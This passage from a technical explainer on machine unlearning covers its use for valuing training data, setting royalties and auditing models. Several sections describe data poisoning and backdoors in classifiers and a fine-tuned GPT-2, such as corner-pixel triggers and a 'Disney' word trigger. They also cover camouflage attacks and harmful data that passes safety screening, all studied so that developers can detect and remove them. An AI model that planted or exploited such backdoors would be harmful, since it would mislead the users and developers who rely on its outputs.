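The last correlation should be negative, because removing a valuable source leaves a worse model. It would be exactly −1 if unlearning reproduced retraining perfectly, since a source's estimated value is the full model's score minus the score without that source. These results hardly support the developers' conclusion that the method is reliable. With ten sources, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 in size before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and only one of the four image results does.

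The test was also hard, because random tenths of a dataset are nearly interchangeable. Their true contributions differ little, so noise in training can easily change their ranking. The low correlations with Shapley values are even less surprising, because the method was estimating a different quantity.

The developers compute the "exact" values by treating the source and all the remaining data as two parties. Their formula, ½[V(source) + V(all) − V(rest)], leaves out the untrained model's score. In the example, this gives 23 instead of 18. The extra 5 points are the same for every source, so they don't affect a ranking, but anyone who paid by this formula would credit a useless source with 5 points of accuracy.

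The text correlations cannot come from a single ranking of three sources. Without ties, the rank correlation of n items is 1 − 6Σd²/(n³ − n), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks, so three items can only give 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. The unrounded figures, 0.143 and −0.543, are both among the 36 values possible for six untied items. Averaging over repeated runs could also produce numbers other than those four, but the match with six items is unlikely to be a coincidence. The developers may have divided the text into six parts for this test, though they describe only three. With six items, neither correlation would be distinguishable from chance.

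A separate test removed one whole class of images, or one of the text sources, and compared the unlearned model's score with the retrained model's. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.67 on CIFAR-10, 0.81 on text and −0.10 on FMNIST. So on FMNIST, unlearning ranked the classes in an order unrelated to the one from retraining, although classes differ from each other far more than random tenths of the data do.

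The language model's predictions were also badly damaged. On the text it was supposed to keep, the KL divergence between the unlearned and retrained models was 8.1, compared with 11.0 between an untrained network and the retrained model. By this measure, unlearning had undone about three quarters of the effect of training. The developers' explanation is that small differences add up across the model's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and that the sources share knowledge. If unlearning one source destroys knowledge that the others also supply, the fall in score overstates that source's contribution.

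The evidence for the version with random orders is indirect. The developers ranked 1,000 individual images, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained. Accuracy fell further than with most rival methods, though Beta Shapley, which relies on retraining, did about as well. With 100 random subsets of images, the methods gave nearly the same results. These tests show that the ranking contains some information, but they don't check whether the size of any value is correct.

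### A penalty on the thing being measured

The method uses a penalty to hold the model's predictions steady, and it computes this penalty on the same test set it then uses to measure the fall in score. The developers chose the test set so that the method would work without the retain set. But a source's importance to the score depends on how much losing it changes predictions on the test set, and the penalty resists those changes. It therefore restrains the removal of an important source much more than that of an irrelevant one, which narrows the gap between their measured contributions. Using one half of the test set for the penalty and the other for the score would not remove the bias, because a change that affects one half usually affects the other.

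The size of the distortion depends on the weights. In the one-parameter model trained on 2, 4, 6 and 20, the 20 contributed 4 to the parameter. If both preservation terms have weight λ and training runs until it settles, the estimate of that contribution is 12/(3λ − 1). This gives 6 when λ is 1, the developers' setting, and 1.1 when λ is 4. The estimate is correct only when λ is 4/3, and finding that value requires already knowing the contribution.

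### Removing nearly everything

Random orders require much larger removals than leave-one-out does. With ten equal sources, the stages remove 10% of the data, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. The Shapley formula weights each stage equally, so errors in the large removals count as much as errors in the small ones.

Removing even a little data can damage a model. *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (2025) cites an earlier method that reduced a handwritten-digit classifier's accuracy by over 10% when it removed 0.5% of the training data. If all the data is removed, the model should behave like an untrained network. Gradient ascent instead pushes the model away from the right answers, so it can score below random guessing, while the preservation terms pull it back towards the full model.

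In the two-party example, measuring the source's performance alone requires unlearning all the other data. If the unlearned model scores 20% instead of the correct 40%, the source's Shapley value falls from 18 to ½(20 − 10) + ½(80 − 74) = 8, even though every other number is exact.

An auditor could avoid the worst of this by training from scratch on small subsets and using unlearning for larger ones. Small subsets take the least time to train on, and unlearning reaches them least reliably. With the three text sources, exact values would take six training runs besides the full model, three on single sources and three on pairs. At the measured speed, that is about 159 hours. Unlearning would take about 49 minutes for the same subsets, if its time grows in proportion to the data removed. Retraining only the three single-source models would take 53 hours, and unlearning would then only have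 to remove one source at a time. Even the full 159 hours is less than a week, so relying on unlearning alone is hard to justify with so few sources.

### Values computed during training

A developer who plans ahead can estimate each example's value while training the model. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) compute Shapley values for each training step, based on how much the test loss would have changed if the step had used only some of the examples in its batch. They then add up each example's values over the whole run.

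A small step changes the loss almost linearly, so there is no need to enumerate subsets. With plain gradient steps, an example's credit is the learning rate times its GradDot product with the test data, and adding these credits up over the steps gives an idealised form of TracIn. A second-order version includes curvature, which lowers an example's credit when the batch contains others like it. The first-order version runs at close to normal training speed, and the second-order version takes about twice as long.

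Wang and colleagues trained GPT2-small on the Pile, a large collection of text, and scored how much its contents contributed to the model's performance on a piece of mathematical writing. Scientific papers from one archive received far more credit than their share of the data. General web pages had positive values at first, then negative values, and later values near zero. In another test, a language model wrote new texts on the same topic as a training passage but in different words. When training data was scored against these texts, the original passage ranked about 142nd out of some 320,000, compared with about 20,900th in a keyword search. A supplier's text can therefore receive credit for outputs that are worded differently.

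These values, however, describe only one run. Each step's comparison starts from a model that has already trained on all the earlier data, so the calculation never uses a model trained without the source. Suppose a one-parameter model starts at 0, the test number is 10, and training takes one step of size ½ on each of two examples that are both 10. The first step lowers the test loss from 50 to 12.5, and the second lowers it from 12.5 to 3.1. The first example gets 37.5 in credit and the second gets 9.4, although they are identical. A Shapley value based on retraining would give each 23.4. Unequal credit may be acceptable for explaining how a run went, but a supplier would have reason to object to being paid less because a random shuffle put their article later.

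The original method also assumes plain gradient steps. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, estimated Shapley values by retraining on random subsets, once with plain steps and once with Adam. The two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. The researchers adapted the in-run calculation to Adam and report a correlation above 0.99 with true marginal contributions, at about 95% of normal training speed. They give the correlation for the plain-step version as 0.11 in one place and 0.74 in another. To make the calculation tractable, they hold fixed the running averages that Adam carries from step to step, so an example gets no credit for its later effect through those averages.

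In-run methods need the test set before training starts. A publisher who wants to know what their articles contributed to an existing model would therefore need the model's saved states, or a method that works on a finished model.

### Paying suppliers

*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes the most developed payment scheme, the Shapley Royalty Share. It calculates Shapley values using the log-probability that a model would generate the picture or text a customer has paid for. Each copyright owner's share of the royalties is their Shapley value divided by the sum of everyone's, with negative values set to zero.

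They tested it with four painters: Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. They trained an image model on other artists' work and then fine-tuned it on different combinations of the four. The largest share went to the painter whose style the picture most resembled. When they asked for pictures based on the uncopyrighted data, the four shares were nearly equal. They regard this as a sign of fairness, but it shows a weakness in dividing a fixed sum. If each painter's work raised the log-probability by 0.01, each would get a quarter of the money, the same as if each had raised it by 10. The sum should depend on the total contribution.

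The way suppliers are grouped also changes how much credit they get. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a "shell company attack", in which a supplier splits its data among subsidiaries. Suppose the data consist of four equivalent blocks, and accuracy with zero to four blocks is 10%, 50%, 66%, 75% and 80%. Two suppliers with two blocks each get 35 points apiece. If one registers its blocks under two names, its total rises to 38.3 and the other supplier's falls to 31.7, although the data are the same. The attack works because the first data added raise accuracy the most, and a supplier that splits its data is first more often.

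Lee and colleagues propose giving each supplier the sum of the Shapley values of its individual examples. Here that sum is 35, however the companies are registered. They prove that no other rule resists such splitting while keeping suitable versions of the original properties. Their algorithm estimates the sum directly, without valuing each example, but still needs scores for many subsets of the data.

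The equal treatment that helped the two news agencies would also reward a plagiarist. According to *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024), someone who duplicates a dataset and adds nothing to it splits its value evenly with the original owner. The proposed remedy credits the creators for the original data and the copier only for any further improvement, but the operator must know who copied whom.

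The choice of test data could also cause disputes. Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, found that the structure of the test set can distort the values. *The Surprising Amount of Arbitrariness in Shapley-Value Data Valuation* argues more broadly that the values depend on many choices by the practitioner, which are often unrelated to the model's task. Suppliers would have an interest in how each of these choices is made.

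Some proposals for paying creators do not start from individual contributions. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a discussion paper for a European Commission consultation on copyright, argues that individual licences cannot cover most of the content in training data, and that existing deals are mainly between the largest developers and the largest rightholders. It proposes a collective payment mechanism tied to the training of AI models. This could raise money without measuring what each article contributed, but someone would still have to decide how to divide it.

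## Finding and confirming mislabelled, poisoned or harmful data

Some data have negative value, and a developer would rather remove them than decide what to pay for them. Workers mislabel photographs, web pages contain errors, and an attacker can *poison* a dataset by planting examples that make the model misbehave. With unlearning, a developer can test a suspicion about such data without retraining:

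1. Choose the suspects. A tip-off may point to them, or a manual check of a random sample. The developer can also make the model forget a bad output and look for the training examples that it then fits worse.
2. Unlearn the suspects from a copy of the full model.
3. Measure the fault and the model's useful abilities separately, before and after.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with randomly chosen sets of the same size.

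Suppose a model answers "aeroplane" to 95% of photographs with a white square in the corner, and the rate falls to 5% after the developer unlearns 500 suspect photographs. Gradient ascent could cause that fall by damaging the whole model, so the developer also needs to check that accuracy on ordinary photographs has not dropped. Even if it hasn't, the fault may be so fragile that any further training disturbs it. The developer can test for this by unlearning 500 random photographs instead. If that lowers the rate to 10%, there is little evidence against the suspect photographs. One random set is too few to judge by, but with 19, suspect photographs that did not cause the fault would produce the largest fall of the 20 sets only about one time in 20. The random sets should also resemble the suspect set in ways that are not under suspicion, such as having the same labels.

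### Why test accuracy misses a wrong label

A single wrong label can have a large effect on one prediction and almost none on test accuracy. The memorisation score captures the effect on the example's own prediction. Following the definition by Feldman (2020), which Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) restate in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, the score of an input x with the label y is

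Pr[A(D) answers y on x] − Pr[A(D∖{x}) answers y on x],

where both probabilities are over the randomness of training.

Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". Models trained on it might answer "chair" 98% of the time and models trained without it 1% of the time, which gives a memorisation score of 0.97. For a typical, correctly labelled cat, models might answer "cat" 99% and 98% of the time, which gives a score of 0.01. But the wrong label hardly affects predictions for other cats, because thousands of correct examples outweigh it. If it causes an error on one very similar picture in a test set of 10,000, removing it raises test accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, which is far too small to detect amid the variation between seeds.

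A photograph can have a high memorisation score because its label is wrong or because it is the only one of its kind, so someone has to check the picture and the model's prediction without it. Mislabelled examples can also have low scores if the error is systematic. If half of all the cats are labelled "dog", removing one of these mislabelled cats barely changes the model's predictions, so that cat's score is low.

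In *Losing is for Cherishing*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced Unlearning Shapley, which values data by making a model forget it in random orders. They tested whether these values could expose wrong labels. They took 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and FMNIST, flipped the labels of 20% of them, and counted how many of the flipped images they found as they went through the images ranked by value. They then divided larger samples into 100 subsets and flipped the labels in ten. Unlearning Shapley did poorly on single images. On subsets it did worse than Shapley methods that retrain the model, but better than one that replaces the model with a simple nearest-neighbour classifier.

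Ma and colleagues suggest that unlearning wrong knowledge affects a trained model's performance less than retraining does. Memorisation explains why single wrong labels have so little effect on test accuracy, but not the gap between unlearning and retraining methods. Both methods are meant to estimate the same quantity, and they would have found the same labels if the unlearned models had matched the retrained ones.

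The procedure may be partly to blame. Gradient ascent on the cat mislabelled as "chair" trains the model away from "chair" without training it towards "cat". The method also penalises changes to test predictions, which makes it harder to correct the damage from a wrong label. The values for subsets came from only ten random orders, so they contained a lot of sampling noise. A developer looking for single wrong labels would probably do better to unlearn each suspect example and check the model's answer on that example instead of test accuracy.

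### When only part of the bad data is known

Developers who find some poisoned examples rarely find them all. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) gave that name to the problem of repairing a model when only a representative part of the manipulated data is known. If M is the set of all manipulated examples and S is the set the developer has identified, the usual retrained model, A(D∖S), is still trained on the rest of M and may have the same fault. The standard for a repair is therefore A(D∖M), which the developer can't train without knowing what M contains. Goel and colleagues judge a repair by the model's accuracy on the affected kind of input, measured against the true labels, and its accuracy on everything else.

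They tested two manipulations, varying the share of manipulated images that was identified from 10% to 100% in each. In the first, they turned about three pixels white in the bottom right corner of 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and relabelled those images as class zero. A model trained on these images learns to predict class zero whenever an image contains the white pixels. This behaviour is called a *backdoor*, and the pixels are its *trigger*. In the second, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, 5,000 images in all.

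Retraining without the identified images brought no improvement against the backdoor until the developers had found at least 80% of the poisoned images. Finding 80% left 100 poisoned images among 49,600, which was still too many to remove the backdoor completely. With the mislabelled cats and dogs, retraining helped more as the developers identified a larger share of the images. The difference makes sense because a few examples can teach a model a simple rule about white pixels, whereas each remaining swapped label adds only a little to the model's confusion between cats and dogs.

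Most of the unlearning methods tested also train on the remaining data, so they had the same weakness. The exception was Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which does no further training. SSD measures how sensitive the loss is to each parameter, both on the forget set and on the full training data, and shrinks the parameter if the ratio of the first to the second exceeds a threshold. With only 50 of the 500 poisoned images identified, SSD removed the backdoor. It took under two minutes, while retraining took 50 minutes.

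Where SSD succeeded, it also lowered accuracy on unaffected images, by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. It had no effect on the errors caused by swapping cat and dog labels. Goel and colleagues found that the backdoor depended heavily on a few parameters, with ratios as high as 800. For the swapped labels, no ratio reached 200, so there was no small group of parameters for SSD to shrink.

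On medical scans with two possible labels, a method called SCRUB also worked when only a small share of the poisoned data had been identified. SCRUB trains the model away from its old answers on the forget set and towards them on the retain set. With two classes, moving away from the wrong answer leads to the right one, but with ten it leaves nine to choose from.

With the fewest labels swapped, the models still performed normally on new pictures of the two classes but kept giving the wrong labels for the manipulated training pictures. A developer who tested only new pictures would have missed the fault, so a check should also include the suspected training pictures, scored against their true labels.

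### Better repairs, and what they measure

*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) improves on SSD by estimating the importance of parameters in a way that produces fewer extreme ratios. It also uses a different stopping rule, shrinking more parameters until the model gives the identified poison its false labels only a fifth as often as it did at the start. Accuracy on the remaining training data is a misleading guide to when to stop, because the undiscovered poison still carries false labels. If 400 poisoned images are left among 49,900, a perfect repair can lower the measured accuracy by up to 0.8 points, which could be mistaken for damage to the model.

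The next table gives averages over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 100 to 1,000 poisoned images. "Repaired" is the model's accuracy on images with the trigger, as a percentage of the accuracy of a model trained without poison.

| Method | Repaired, 10–100% of poison identified | Change in ordinary accuracy (points) | Repaired, one image identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 18.2% | 0 | 18.2% |
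| Retraining without the identified poison | 40.7% | 0.0 | 19.5% |
| SSD | 83.4% | −5.7 | 18.2% |
| Potion | 93.7% | −1.4 | 68.0% |

Potion repaired the model better than SSD and did less damage. Results for retraining varied widely around the average, because retraining repairs the model completely when all the poison is known and hardly at all when little of it is. With one poisoned image, SSD left the model unchanged, while Potion mostly repaired it.

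These results are impressive as repairs, but they would mislead an auditor trying to measure what the identified images contributed. If one image out of 500 is removed and the model retrained, the backdoor stays, so that image's leave-one-out contribution is practically zero. Potion can remove most of the backdoor when given only that image, so an auditor who subtracted the repaired model's score from the original's would attribute nearly the whole fault to it. This is because Potion removes a concept instead of untraining an example. Its result does support the conclusion that the fault comes from a pattern the suspect images share.

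Whether a method works also depends on how alike the bad examples are. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues tested methods on random wrong labels, swaps between two classes, and a trigger. Potion did very well on the trigger, for which it was designed, but failed on random wrong labels, which have no common pattern and probably no common set of parameters. Another method gives each example its own neurons during training to memorise its peculiarities, then switches those neurons off. It dealt with random wrong labels but not with the trigger, because the neurons that all the examples share had learned the trigger.

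Their own method, REM, adds new neurons to the finished model, removes as much of the bad data's effect as it can without using the retain set, and then trains on the remaining data. This training brings back the effect of the undiscovered poison, but REM steers that effect into the new neurons, which the developer then discards. They report that REM was the only method that did well, or as well as any rival, on all three kinds of error with 10% to 100% of the bad data identified. This matters because auditors usually don't know in advance what kind of error they are dealing with.

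Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, also report successful unlearning with only 10% of the corrupted data identified. Their method, RELOAD, takes one step of gradient ascent, resets the parameters most closely tied to the forget set, and then trains on the retain set. This result is surprising because the retain set still contains the undiscovered errors, which made earlier methods fail. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) addresses a harder case, in which the developer no longer has the training data and works from a sample of similarly corrupted images.

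### When unlearning leaves the poison in place

Finding all the poison does not guarantee that unlearning will remove its effect. An early test in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) involved swapping labels between pairs of classes, such as cats and trucks, and no method completely restored the model's accuracy. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They gave eight unlearning methods every poisoned example as the forget set and up to 10% of the computation used in training. The models were ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned on film reviews. They used four kinds of attack:

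- An *indiscriminate* attack lowers accuracy on everything.
- A *targeted* attack makes the model misclassify one chosen photograph, by means of slight changes to other photographs.
- A *backdoor* attack changed the labels of film reviews containing the word "Disney".
- A *Gaussian* attack adds faint random noise to some examples. It does no harm, but leaves a trace that the researchers can measure.

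No method removed all four. The figures for the indiscriminate attack show what an auditor would have concluded about the poison. With 1,250 poisoned images, the full model's test accuracy was 69.6%. The last column is that accuracy minus each altered model's accuracy.

| Procedure, after ten passes over the data | Test accuracy | Contribution of the poison (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 89.2% | −19.6 |
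| Further training on the retain set | 86.7% | −17.1 |
| SCRUB | 84.2% | −14.5 |
| Further training of the last three layers | 63.8% | +5.8 |
| Resetting and retraining the last three layers | 43.3% | +26.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 10.0% | +59.6 |

Three of these methods would have led the auditor to report that the poison was helpful. Further training on the retain set came within three points of the true figure, and SCRUB recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB completely fails against indiscriminate attacks, a harsher verdict than their own numbers support. But they chose the learning rates that gave the best accuracy, and an auditor without a retrained model would have less information for making that choice. They also placed no limit on how far this attack could alter an image, and acknowledge that such attacks may be unrealistic.

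A method's success against one attack was a poor predictor of its success against the others. Further training on the retain set, the best method in the table, usually failed against the targeted and Gaussian attacks, though it kept the model's accuracy high. Gradient ascent partly removed the effects of both attacks from the image model, but lowered its accuracy by well over ten points.

The Gaussian attack shows incomplete removal most clearly. The researchers compute a statistic that averages zero if the model is independent of the noise the attack added. Its size was 0.35 for the full model. Adding random noise to each step of further training worked better against this attack on images than any other method, but in the run they describe in most detail, the statistic only fell to 0.23, about two thirds of its original size.

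Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations and support them with experiments on linear models. One is that poison moves the parameters further than the same number of ordinary examples, so a short unlearning run may end long before the parameters match those of a retrained model. This also complicates the comparison with random sets, because the procedure may unlearn a random set thoroughly but the suspect examples only partly.

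The other explanation is that poison moves the parameters in directions that clean data do not affect. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, starts with both weights at zero, and has x₂ = 0 in every clean example. The gradient for w₂ is a multiple of x₂, so clean data never change w₂. If training on poisoned examples with x₂ = 1 has moved w₂ to 5, further training on clean data leaves it at 5, while retraining from scratch without the poison leaves it at 0. Clean test data would not reveal the difference, but an attacker could exploit it with any input with x₂ = 1.

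These results seem to conflict with the success of SSD and Potion. Pawelczyk and colleagues tried SSD with a range of settings and found that it failed against their attacks even with all the poison identified. They attribute the difference to their attacks being more adversarial than those in the earlier work. That is plausible, because white pixels in a corner are easier to locate in a few parameters than slight changes spread over whole images. The REM results do not resolve this, since its tests used wrong labels and a visible trigger.

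If a fault remains after the suspect examples are unlearned, those examples may still have contributed to it. The unlearning procedure may not have fully removed their effect, or other bad examples may be enough to cause the fault. Retraining the model without the suspect examples rules out only the first explanation.

The auditor can then reverse the test by adding the suspect data to data they trust. If a model trained on both has the fault and a model trained on the trusted data alone does not, the suspect data can cause the fault. This requires some training, but a small model or a short fine-tuning run may be enough to reproduce a simple backdoor.

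### Faults that need two sets of data

Adding suspect data to other data can also mislead, because the effect of the suspect data may depend on the other data. Clarke and colleagues (November 2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that clean data can bring out the effect of poisoned data that did little alone. The harm then comes from the combination, and the usual ways of assigning contributions divide responsibility for it oddly.

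Suppose a backdoor works 80% of the time in a model trained on both the poisoned and the clean data, 5% of the time in one trained on the poisoned data alone, and never in one trained on the clean data alone or on neither dataset.

| Data | Leave-one-out contribution to the backdoor | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 80 points | 42.5 points |
| Clean | 75 points | 37.5 points |

Leave-one-out attributes almost the whole fault to each set, and the Shapley value attributes nearly half of it to the clean data. Both calculations are correct, since removing either set would largely remove the fault. But the clean data may be useful and its supplier innocent, and measuring effects cannot show which set someone tampered with. An auditor who unlearned only the clean data, saw the backdoor disappear and stopped there would drop the wrong supplier. Testing the two sets separately and together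 at least shows that the fault depends on both.

A supplier can also plant data whose removal causes harm. *Machine Unlearning: Taxonomy, Metrics, Applications, Challenges, and Prospects* (2024), a survey, describes an attack in which camouflage examples hide the effect of poisoned data until someone has the camouflage examples unlearned.

Reading suspect examples can help separate poisoned from harmless data, especially when labels are plainly false or the same odd phrase recurs, but it is not a reliable filter. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that harmful training data can pass safety screening. A developer who tests only the data that a screen has flagged would miss these cases, so some of the sets to unlearn should come from material that looked acceptable.

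## Testing whether the unlearned model matches a retrained one

Suppose the full model has a loss of 0.1 on one of its training photographs (90% confidence in the label), while models retrained without that photograph have a loss of 0.9 on it (41% confidence). The photograph's contribution, measured as the rise in loss without it, is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An auditor who doesn't know the 0.9 runs gradient ascent, stops at a loss of 3.0, and reports a contribution of 2.9, more than three and a half times the true value. Stopping at 0.3 would have given 0.2, a quarter of the true value.

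The ascent passed 0.9 on its way to 3.0 because nothing in the procedure indicates that it should stop at 0.9. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) call this the missing-targets problem in *Attribute-to-Delete*. Overshooting also distorts other scores, because pushing the label's probability down to 5% changes features that the model uses for similar photographs. For instance, retraining might raise the loss on a set of test photographs from 0.50 to 0.52, while overshooting might raise it to 0.60. The auditor would then report a contribution of 0.10 instead of 0.02.

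Stopping every run at the same loss doesn't help. Suppose a second photograph has many near-copies in the retain set, so the full model's loss on it is also 0.1 but the retrained model's is only 0.15. The two photographs contribute 0.8 and 0.05, but if the auditor raises the loss on both to 3.0, each appears to contribute 2.9. If the two losses rise together and the auditor stops when their average matches the retrained model's, at 0.525, each appears to contribute about 0.43, which is too low for the first photograph and too high for the second.

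Gradient ascent may be hard to control even when the target probabilities are known. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, used it to make a language model forget 100 random strings. They knew how probable each string was to models that had never trained on it, and stopped applying gradient ascent to a string once its probability fell to that level. Many strings kept getting less probable after that, probably because the model was learning to give any random string a high loss.

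Sometimes unlearning should hardly raise the loss on the forget set above the loss on new data. According to a bound in *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025), a retrained model's accuracy on 1,000 randomly chosen forgotten examples will be within five percentage points of its accuracy on new data at least 98.6% of the time. A classifier that correctly labels 88% of new photographs should therefore still label most of the forgotten ones correctly. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) accordingly treats accuracy on the forget set as an error whether it is above or below the retrained model's.

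Gradient ascent can move a parameter in the wrong direction. Suppose a feature occurs in 90 of 900 retained examples and 5 of 100 forgotten ones, always with the same label. Removing the forget set raises the feature's frequency from 9.5% to 10%, so its weight should rise. For a model much like logistic regression, with a regularisation strength of 0.1, the formulas that Mavrothalassitis and colleagues derive give a weight of 0.549 for the full model and 0.567 for the retrained one. Gradient descent on the retain set combined with ascent on the forget set settles at 0.352. The estimated effect of removing the forget set therefore has the wrong sign and is more than ten times too large. Stopping early doesn't help, because the first step already moves the weight away from 0.567.

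### Membership tests and U-LiRA

An auditor who can retrain some models can check for these errors. Most tests compare the models' outputs rather than their parameters, because two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, cites work showing that a model can pass one test and fail another.

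Many output tests adapt *membership inference*, in which an attacker tries to work out from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. In a simple version, the tester collects the unlearned model's losses on the forget set and on new examples. The tester then trains a classifier on half of each group to tell the two apart, and measures its accuracy on the other half. An accuracy of 50% means that the classifier can't distinguish forgotten examples from new ones by their losses.

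This test pools all the examples, so it can miss errors that cancel out. The two photographs above, both at a loss of 0.525, would look like ordinary new photographs. U-LiRA, a test from Hayes and colleagues, instead treats each example separately:

1. Train many models on random samples of the data, so that each example is in some samples and not in others.
2. Unlearn random forget sets from these models.
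3. For one example, collect the outputs of models that unlearned it and of models that never trained on it. The output is the log-odds of the correct label, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability.
4. Fit a normal curve to each group of outputs.
5. Compute the output of a model that played no part in fitting the curves, and guess "forgotten" or "never seen" according to which curve is higher at that point.
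6. Repeat this for many examples and models, half of them forgotten and half never seen, and report the share of correct guesses.

For the photograph in the opening example, losses of 3.0 and 0.9 correspond to log-odds of −2.9 and −0.4. If both groups spread around these values with a standard deviation of 1, the attacker guesses correctly about 90% of the time.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 copies of ResNet-18, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. From each copy they unlearned 40 different sets of 200 images, which gave 10,240 unlearned models. Before unlearning, the pooled test and U-LiRA were both right more than 78% of the time. The pooled test's accuracy fell below 55% for the two best methods, SCRUB and one that also pushes many parameters to zero. On these methods, U-LiRA's lead over random guessing was two to three times as large as the pooled test's. The tests ranked the unlearning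 methods in a similar order, so the pooled test may be good enough for choosing a method, though not for estimating that method's error.

Unlearning also changed the models' behavior on the data they were meant to retain. After one method that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with gradient descent on the retain set, nearly 70% of the retained examples were easier to identify as training data than before. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the extra training on the retain set causes overfitting. An auditor would attribute any effect of this overfitting on the score to the forget set.

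They also fine-tuned Google's language model PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers plus 300 made-up items: random strings, private details and false answers. They then tried to unlearn each kind of made-up item. U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80% for the private details or the false answers. Further training on the retain set did unlearn the random strings after two passes, but then it overshot. By the tenth pass, U-LiRA could identify them as easily as before unlearning.

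U-LiRA needs so many models that researchers may be tempted to use fewer. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports U-LiRA accuracies of 68% to 98% for methods that remove a whole class, based on three unlearned and three retrained models. With so few models, the attack relies on statistics for whole classes, so it appears to lose the comparison of individual examples that made U-LiRA stronger than earlier tests.

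### The first unlearning competition

The first NeurIPS competition on unlearning, held from September to November 2023, also compared models one example at a time. In it, 1,121 teams tried to remove the influence of some people's photographs from a model that estimated age from faces (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024, *Are we making progress in unlearning?*). Their methods were allowed only about a fifth of the time that retraining would take.

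For each forgotten photograph, the organisers compared the outputs of 512 unlearned and 512 retrained models and looked for the threshold, or pair of thresholds, that best separated the two groups. They converted the error rates into an estimate of the ε in the formal definition of approximate unlearning:

ε ≈ the larger of ln((1 − δ − FPR) / FNR) and ln((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR),

where FPR and FNR are the shares of each kind of model that the rule puts in the wrong group. If both are 10% and δ is zero, ε is 2.2. Every increase of 0.5 in ε halved the points for that photograph. The organisers also lowered the total score if the unlearned model was less accurate than a retrained one.

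Several of the leading entries beat the established methods, including SCRUB. The entry with the best forgetting score deleted 99% of the model's weights, but it also lost the most accuracy. The organisers also tested the most common measure in the literature, the gap in forget-set accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained model. Methods with similar gaps had very different forgetting scores, so matching the retrained model's accuracy does not show that the two models give similar outputs for individual photographs.

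The competition's test would take far too much compute for routine use. In its most rigorous form, with 20 repetitions of 1,024 fresh models of each kind, it would take 20,480 training runs with the forget set and as many without it. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation that takes more compute than retraining defeats the purpose, unless its result carries over to other forget sets. Versions that took less compute mostly ranked the methods in the same order, but the least demanding one, which the competition itself had used, underrated one of the leading entries. It created all the unlearned models from a single full model. An auditor who has only one full model could misjudge methods in the same way.

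### Why random guessing passes U-LiRA and fails KLoM

Suppose unlearning damages a ten-class classifier so badly that it gives every class a probability of 10%. The log-odds of the correct label are then −2.2 for every photograph, forgotten or new. In U-LiRA, the curve for unlearned models becomes a spike at −2.2, and so every output of the model under test falls on it. The attacker therefore always guesses "forgotten", which is right for all the forgotten photographs and wrong for all the new ones, so the overall accuracy is 50%, the same as for perfect unlearning.

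Georgiev and colleagues came close to this result with gradient ascent. Its U-LiRA accuracy was near 50% when they let the model's ordinary accuracy fall by about 20 points. Hayes and colleagues had discarded failed runs to avoid such cases. An auditor who used a model that guesses at random would attribute all of the full model's accuracy above 10% to the forget set.

Georgiev and colleagues' own test, KLoM, compares the unlearned models directly with retrained ones. The name stands for "KL divergence of margins", and a *margin* measures how strongly a classifier favours the correct class over the others. The test has five steps:

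1. Train 100 models without the forget set.
2. Train 100 models on all the data and unlearn the forget set from each.
3. For one photograph, compute the margin in all 200 models and sort the margins into 20 bins.
4. Write p for the share of retrained models in a bin and q for the share of unlearned models, and add up p · ln(p / q) over the bins. To avoid dividing by zero, count an empty bin as 0.00001.
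5. Repeat for photographs from the forget set, the retain set and a set of new photographs, and report a high percentile for each, such as the 95th.

A score of zero means that the two groups have the same distribution. Models that guess at random all fall into one bin, so they would fail if the retrained models spread evenly over five other bins. The score would then be ln(0.2 / 0.00001) = 9.9, close to the maximum of about 12. The overshot photograph in the opening example would also fail. For two normal curves with the same spread, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between their means, in standard deviations, which here gives about 3.3.

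KLoM is much less sensitive to small errors. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation adds only 0.005 to KLoM, while a single retrained model in a bin with no unlearned models adds 0.07. Yet if results on many test photographs shift slightly in the same direction, the average score can change noticeably. An auditor should therefore also compare the average scores of the unlearned and retrained models, and compute KLoM between two separate sets of retrained models to see how far from zero it can be by chance alone.

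### What newer evaluations found

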